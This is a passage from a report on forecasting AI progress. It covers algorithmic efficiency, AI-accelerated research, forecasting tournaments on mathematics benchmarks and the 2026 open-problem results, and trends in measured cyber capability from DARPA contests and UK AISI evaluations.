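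A cleaner method is to fix the level of performance and measure how much computing it takes to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for ImageNet. Their target was 79.1% accuracy with five guesses, the score of an AlexNet they had retrained. For each later network, they multiplied three numbers:

training computing = operations per photograph × photographs per pass × passes needed to reach the target

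EfficientNet, a network from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less computing. Over seven years, that is equivalent to halving the computing needed roughly every 16 months. Cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the reduction in computing would have been 30-fold. The measure also starts only once a system has reached the target, so it leaves out the progress AlexNet made. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, acknowledged that a new capability probably represents more progress than later reductions in computing do. It also estimated that a year later AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, needed an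 eighth of the computing to reach the level of the previous version.

Most later estimates are higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws on a 2022 study that put the halving time for image recognition at nine months (95% interval 4 to 25). For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* look for newer models that match an older one's general capability with less training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the price of running a finished model, adjusted for falling hardware prices.

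A halving time of *m* months means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/*m*) a year, which puts the estimates on one scale:

| Source | What stays fixed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× |
| 2022 study used by Tadepalli | Accuracy in image recognition | 2.5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | How well a model predicts text | 2.7× |
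| *The Price of Progress* | Test scores, by cost of running the model | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many tests | 6× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Capability level | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) |

The 6× figure comes from a review of the evidence by Epoch AI. The review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives its own best guess as 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. These differences have large practical effects. If training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today and hardware prices stay the same, a group with $1 million could afford it in about four years at 3× a year, in two years at 10×, and in just over one year at 60×.

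Estimates vary partly because some rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computing power. A year at that rate would give an absurd gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. Estimates also vary because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Epoch AI cites a language model that kept 97% of the large model's capabilities with 3% of the training computing power, but that saving leaves out the computing power used to train the large model.

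The gains also depend on how much computing a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed individual improvements from small language models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than half. The switch from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one, and the advantage kept growing with scale. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023.

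If they are right, much of the apparent steady flow of new ideas came from developers running a few old ideas on ever larger computers. A forecaster then can't treat computing and methods as separate trends, because a slowdown in spending would also slow measured progress in methods. The evidence is far from conclusive, though, because the experiments used small models and the estimates for the largest scale extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude.

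### Data as an input

Hardware prices fall steadily, but a new dataset often arrives all at once or takes decades of work done for other purposes. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition two years after the organisers released their labelled photographs. The AlexNet entry trained on extra photographs did only about one percentage point better than the one trained without them, and part of that gain came from combining more networks. Having a large labelled collection seems to have mattered more than making it larger.

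AlphaFold2's essential data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had been adding measured protein structures since 1971. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 of these structures. It reported that training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a modest amount for a large company. A forecaster who looked only at computing power would have missed the largest investment behind the result, the measurement of the structures, which public funders had mostly paid for long before DeepMind existed.

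RNA is a useful comparison because the contest and many of the methods are the same. Structures containing only RNA make up about 1% of the archive, which probably helps explain why neural networks have been less successful with RNA than with proteins.

In Go, computing power could replace data because a program can play itself and the rules determine who won. The 2017 version of AlphaGo learned without any human games and became stronger than its predecessors. Computers cannot yet check a predicted RNA shape as easily and reliably, so someone has to measure the real molecule. The number of new RNA structures that laboratories publish each year is therefore a better early indicator of progress in CASP's RNA category than the computing power of its entrants.

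### Would a rich entrant have been a warning sign?

The breakthroughs followed different changes in inputs, and outsiders could see some of these earlier than others.

| Breakthrough | What had changed | Earliest clear public sign |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012 | A large labelled dataset and cheap graphics processors | A neural network's win on traffic signs in 2011 |
| Go, 2015–2016 | A company team with a large cluster | A paper on Go networks by DeepMind and Toronto researchers, December 2014 |
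| CASP, 2018 and 2020 | A company laboratory, using decades of public data | Better contact predictions in 2016; DeepMind's win in 2018 |
| DARPA, 2005 | More teams, a larger prize and another year of work | DARPA's own tests, May to October 2005 |
| RoboCup, 2025–2026 | Strong commercial robots | Deliveries to teams in spring 2025 |

A rich company was behind the breakthrough in only two of the five competitions. At ImageNet, AlexNet's university team needed only two gaming graphics processors, and large companies won later. In Go, a forecaster who took DeepMind's paper seriously would have had ten months' notice of the win over Fan Hui. In CASP, DeepMind won with its first entry in 2018, so its arrival gave forecasters no useful notice of that result but two years' notice of the much better one in 2020.

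Heavy spending did not always predict success. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before giving up on driverless taxis, and the Army's Future Combat Systems program failed despite having far more money than any team in DARPA's races. Facebook, one of the world's richest companies, assigned only one or two people to Go, so a sponsor's identity was a poor guide to the size of its effort.

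Two further questions help to separate these cases: whether existing programs improve with more computing power, and whether the entrant can obtain enough examples to learn from. Go met both conditions by 2014, but driverless cars did not meet the second, because the rare events that matter most take millions of miles to collect. When a well-funded team enters such a contest, a forecaster should move the expected date of success much earlier if both answers are yes, and only slightly earlier otherwise. This rule fits cases whose outcomes are already known, but it needs testing on new ones.

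### When AI does part of the research

Until recently, people did nearly all the research, so forecasters could estimate research effort by counting researchers. That method is no longer reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause.

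The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also said a true overall figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

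Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Suppose growth in training computing and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four with the same growth in computing, methods must contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must grow by a factor of 3² = 9. Allowing for uncertainty and for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a factor of very roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

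These figures are much less certain than the doubling itself, because each step in the calculation adds an assumption. Even the doubling is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted evidence includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

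The published points can also be read in other ways. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, and that the faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user's reanalysis, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

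The assessment is still good evidence that a trend fitted to the years before October 2025 will now underestimate this kind of progress. If the old rate put a result four years away, a doubled rate would put it two years away. METR also considers factors of 1.3 and 3 possible, which would put the result about three years or 16 months away, respectively. Whether the faster rate will last is uncertain. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling refutes the strongest claims that a shortage of computing for experiments holds research back, but that such a shortage could still slow research later.

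METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, such as board games and image recognition, whose results a program can grade. AI researchers could write better software for soccer robots just as quickly, but the robots would still need stronger bodies, and programs that predict RNA structures would still depend on laboratories to measure more of them.

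## How well forecasters have predicted AI challenge results

Most of the predictions in this report come from people who happened to publish a date or talk to a journalist, which makes them a poor sample. Since 2016, researchers have also asked many people the same written questions and checked the answers later. The forecasters in these studies usually underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and exam questions. Their record on most other subjects is mixed, and they sometimes overestimated progress.

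### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey's combined forecast that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Chatbots could write good high-school essays by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast. Translation is harder to date, because machines caught up with people sooner in some languages and kinds of text than in others.

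The 2023 survey included harder tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each respondent judged four of 39 tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for each task. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

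One task was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. The respondents' averaged forecast gave AI a 50% chance of completing the task within 27 years, by 2050. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, so the forecast was too late, with an error of 24 years. The respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

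Survey dates like these depend heavily on how the question is worded, which causes errors that a larger sample doesn't reduce. Half of the respondents estimated how likely an event was by fixed years, and the other half estimated when it would reach fixed probabilities. For machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's combined answer was 34 years and the second group's was 17 years. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two events should be nearly the same.

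Researchers' forecast for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from late 2019, also gives 2060. The forecast therefore barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Even then, researchers moved their forecasts later for 11 of the 32 narrower tasks that both of those surveys covered.

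### Two tournaments on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each of four tests as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

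Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score had been 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. On MMLU, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecast distributions.

The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the best score was about 7%, the same forecast would have been nearly six points too high instead of 38 points too low. When scores change in jumps, a yearly measurement can depend this much on its date.

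Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and that forecast had no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% even by 2026, so the surprise was real and the website's design explains little of it.

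Most of the forecasts were much better a year later. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scores forecasts for June 2023 that he and Metaculus users had made in July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle, and Metaculus did about equally well. But Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

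The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a larger tournament in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months, and tried to persuade one another along the way. By 2025 the answers to 38 of their 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

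| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, whose early forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. A score of 50.3% was published around the time of those forecasts, and part of the experts' advantage may have been that they heard about it in time, as Steinhardt suggests. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

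### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold. In 2019 a group of researchers set the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win gold. Under the rules proposed on its website, the AI would receive each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and return a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. Entrants would also have to publish their program before the contest began.

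Daniel Selsam, who created the challenge, made no rules for solutions in ordinary language. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023) recalled that this was because Selsam thought such solutions were so hard for an AI to produce that he said he would resign if one did.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about AlphaGo, also disagreed about the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years at 4%.

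At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result, but experts first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and the computation took two to three days. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model solved the same five problems under the same time limit and without tools.

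Yudkowsky won, but his forecast was poor. His Brier score was (1 − 0.16)² = 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. They had agreed in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had, so a reader who trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano suggested that even this update was too large, since neither had thought very carefully about the question. He had also written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Few forecasters say in advance how a surprise would change their other beliefs, though doing so makes the result much more useful.

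The best early forecast came from Manifold, a website where people bet play money. In early 2022, its market on an Olympiad gold by 2025 stood at 58%, for a Brier score of 0.18. A trader who thought this was far too high then pushed it down to 40%. But a price that one person could move that far represented the opinions of very few people.

Nobody has clearly won the Grand Challenge under its original rules. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on its committee, wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that the intent was "absolutely" to require proof-checking software and open-source methods. AI succeeded first at the version that Selsam had considered too hard to plan for. As a result, a question about "an AI winning Olympiad gold" would have resolved yes in July 2025, while one about the Grand Challenge would have stayed open.

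The 2025 medal was also partly due to luck. Epoch AI explains in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems rated 25 or less on a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, while the sixth rated 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and five had been this manageable only once before since 2000. Existing models could already solve some problems of similar difficulty, so the medal mainly showed that the new models made fewer mistakes. With an ordinary set of problems they might have won silver, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

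Luck with the problems could have changed who won the bet, but it would probably have moved the date by no more than a year. In July 2026 Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42 points, which only seven of the 666 human contestants reached, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

### The open problems solved in 2026

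On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

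People had been forecasting such results for years, and company founders gave the boldest dates. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* records a 2024 interview in which Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of the AI company Harmonic suggested 2028 for a first Millennium problem and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. Even these dates were too cautious, by two and three years respectively. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closest. At the beginning of 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and a rival solved one about 20 months later.

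Forecasting websites were more doubtful:

- In July 2025 a Manifold market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, gave a 31% chance.
- In November 2025 users of Metaculus gave 38% to AI solving whichever problem fell next (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*).
- A stricter Metaculus question from 2024, *When will an AI system, operating independently*, required the AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 18 forecasters had a median of August 2035.

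Metaculus users were right to give AI only a 1% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025 (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*).

The largest expert forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of about 20% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. For 2040, the experts' figure was 60% (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

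The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the institute waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet and also requires general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. The 2% will almost certainly count as a good forecast, because OpenAI's solution can't qualify before September 2028. The institute took seven years after publication to recognize the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier. If recognition takes as long this time, it will come in 2033, and the experts' 20% for 2030 will look accurate even though AI solved the problem four years before the deadline.

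None of these questions covered the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many computer scientists assumed it was true, so few would have thought to ask when an AI would refute it. Forecasters can be right about every listed problem and still miss an important result that isn't on the list.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Participants in the 2022 tournament were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air were even further off. The median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

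There are also cases within AI. Steinhardt's tournament included a test of recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the program, and scores on it rose more slowly than forecast. Another example comes from a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025, which Epoch AI analysed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
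|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

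The respondents' forecasts were close on the test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The respondents were an unusual group, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their accuracy on the test scores suggests that people who expect fast progress can forecast it well, but it is weak evidence about experts in general.

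Forecasts of AI's economic and social effects don't share a single bias, since the errors on revenue and public concern went in opposite directions. Forecasts about physical tasks also erred both ways. Companies promised driverless cars years too early, while Jacky Baltes expected humanoid robots to run decades later than they did.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra listed tasks that she thought AI had an 80% or a 20% chance of completing by December, and in August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, since several systems had already solved the hardest Olympiad problem. Progress in playing and designing games was a little ahead. Progress in video and organising events was roughly on track, and she thought AI was still far from planning a wedding for 100 guests by itself.

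A plausible explanation is that a computer or an examiner can check a proof, so developers can train a program on millions of attempts. A program can't practise planning a wedding that often, and it also depends on caterers and other people replying. If that is right, forecasters should expect progress to exceed expectations most on tasks whose results are easy to check. Cotra's list had only two tasks in each category, though, and she chose ones that were easy to specify, which probably favoured AI.

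### Judgement and extrapolation

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It was perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no sign that it beat continuing the trend.

The questions were easy for these rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH in 2021, assuming no change would have given a forecast of about 7%, even further from the actual 50.3% than the forecasters' 12.7%. On the Olympiad, Christiano pointed out that there was almost no trend to extend. Trend extrapolation worked for handicap games in Go because the data covered decades, but most AI tests are new when people first forecast their results.

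Even when past data show a trend, the trend can change. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI companies' revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. These respondents also started from an outdated figure. The revenue rate at the end of 2024 was already about $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion.

Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland assumed this share would roughly double every year and forecast 2.2% for 2027, while the median LEAP expert forecast 7.3%. Mayland thinks the experts gave too little weight to regulation and manufacturing. The result will soon allow a cleaner comparison, because this is one of the few cases in which an extrapolation and an expert panel made clearly different forecasts in advance.

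### How forecasters have changed their minds

LEAP asks the same panellists some questions more than once. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

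Experts and superforecasters both thought artificial general intelligence was 80% likely to arrive this century. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's definition requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. More than half of the panel must also agree that this has happened, so respondents were partly forecasting each other's opinions. Such questions are easy to misread, and the institute had to correct its account of another one after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected.

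AI nearly reached one shorter-term forecast before the survey closed. METR measures how long software tasks take a human expert, and finds the longest ones that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The panel gave all these answers before AI solved the open problems of the autumn.

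*A visualization of changing AI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks named forecasters who follow AI closely. They mostly shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in early 2026. In the first months of 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AI replacing a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. If forecasters simply lagged behind AI progress, they would have kept shortening their timelines.

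### Why a handful of misses cannot establish a bias

The superforecasters of 2022 gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI results in their tournament. The same advance in language models raised all four scores, so their error is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of these probabilities, about 1 in 32,000. If they were as closely linked as possible, it would be the probability of the least likely result, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is still a bad miss.

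The direction of the errors raises the same problem. If forecasters are unbiased, about half of all results should come out above their median forecast. Four independent results would all come out above it by chance one time in 16, so that outcome would be modest evidence of bias. If one cause moves all four results together, the same outcome would happen one time in two and would be hardly any evidence of bias.

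Adding tournaments helps less than it seems to, because they share questions. Hypermind, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute all asked about MATH and MMLU, and the questions on the Olympiad and the Millennium problems are also about mathematics. Testing for a general bias would take dozens of questions whose answers depend on different things, such as robot hardware, drug trials, electricity supply and sales. Someone would have to choose them before knowing which fields would advance quickly.

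The evidence so far supports only the claim that most forecasters have underestimated how quickly language models would improve at mathematics and exams. Someone forecasting a new test of that kind should assign more probability to a very high score than the typical expert did in 2022. But moving every AI forecast earlier by a fixed amount would be a mistake. The 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were already too high, and this adjustment would have made them worse.

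## Forecasts and results for cyberattack, biology and AI research

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. Companies and governments plan safeguards around when they expect such a capability to arrive, so a bad forecast does more harm here than one about the Mathematical Olympiad. In biology, forecasters have already made large errors in both directions.

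### DARPA's two hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, security experts attack one another's software while repairing their own. According to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, DARPA wanted to prepare for a future in which machines could compete with the best of these experts. It set no date and wrote only that the technology "may someday" end attackers' advantage over defenders.

More than 100 teams entered DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and competed for nearly $4 million (DARPA, 2016). The machines scored points by protecting their own programs, keeping them running, and finding weaknesses in opponents' programs (Computerworld). The blogger fuzyll analysed the score data, which cover 96 rounds, most with 15 programs to defend.

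Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge although it was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds. Doing nothing left a machine's programs running, whereas a bad repair could break them, so the final ranking is a poor measure of how well Mayhem could find flaws. Mayhem then became the first machine invited to the human tournament at the DEF CON security conference, according to DARPA (2016). It was ahead of some human teams at times but finished last. This gave forecasters only one comparison with people, which isn't enough to project a trend.

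DARPA started its second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in 2023. The 2016 final used programs written for that event, but the AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software in two programming languages. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, explains that the teams' systems used large language models to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many there were to find.

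| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 5 | 28 |
| Challenges | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024). The counts for the final come from *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that worked with DARPA on the contest.

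The percentages depend on the denominator. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams found, but 43 out of 54 is 80%. The figure matches only if the denominator is the 63 challenges. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* instead uses 70 known flaws, which gives 77% found and 61% repaired. A 2024 forecasting question about whether teams would find 80% of the planted flaws could therefore resolve either way based on DARPA's own documents.

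DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per successful task, compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people for reporting flaws. But that average counts repairs as separate successes, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. That is still cheap for some kinds of flaw, but not obviously cheaper than paying people.

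The software and the flaws were different in the two rounds, so the rise from 37% to 86% does not reliably measure a year of progress. DARPA made the finalists agree to release their systems, so somebody could correct for this, as Yuan and colleagues did for CASP, by running the 2025 systems on the 2024 challenges.

After the contest, DARPA offered finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems to look for flaws in important open-source software. The finalists had found 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

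### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR devised a measure that can show a trend, which a contest held only twice cannot, and other evaluators have adopted it for cyberattack. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, and the time they take on each one counts as its length. A model then attempts the same tasks, and the evaluator fits a curve to its successes and failures, which shows its success rate falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

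Suppose the curve for some model is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/4)

where *t* is the time in hours that a person needs. The model succeeds on 94% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%. Somebody who needed it to be right 99% of the time could trust it only with tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes.

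A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, though the model may finish them in ten minutes. It applies only to tasks like those in the test.

### How fast cyber capabilities have grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models for cyber skills since 2023. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks, and two years later they completed about half, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

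In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had said its trends were not forecasts, but anyone who used either as a forecast underestimated progress within months. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend, which was also hard to tell after AlexNet in 2012.

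Elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from an AI system during a test, makes the rate even harder to estimate. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word) per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by that much, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

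Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with the smaller budget. Going from there to 16 hours takes just under six doublings:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 minutes to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 3 years 11 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9× | 2 years 4 months |
| 2.9 months | About 17× | 1 year 5 months |

These three rates imply very different amounts of time for a defender to prepare for the 16-hour level, partly because of differences in how much the evaluator spent on testing.

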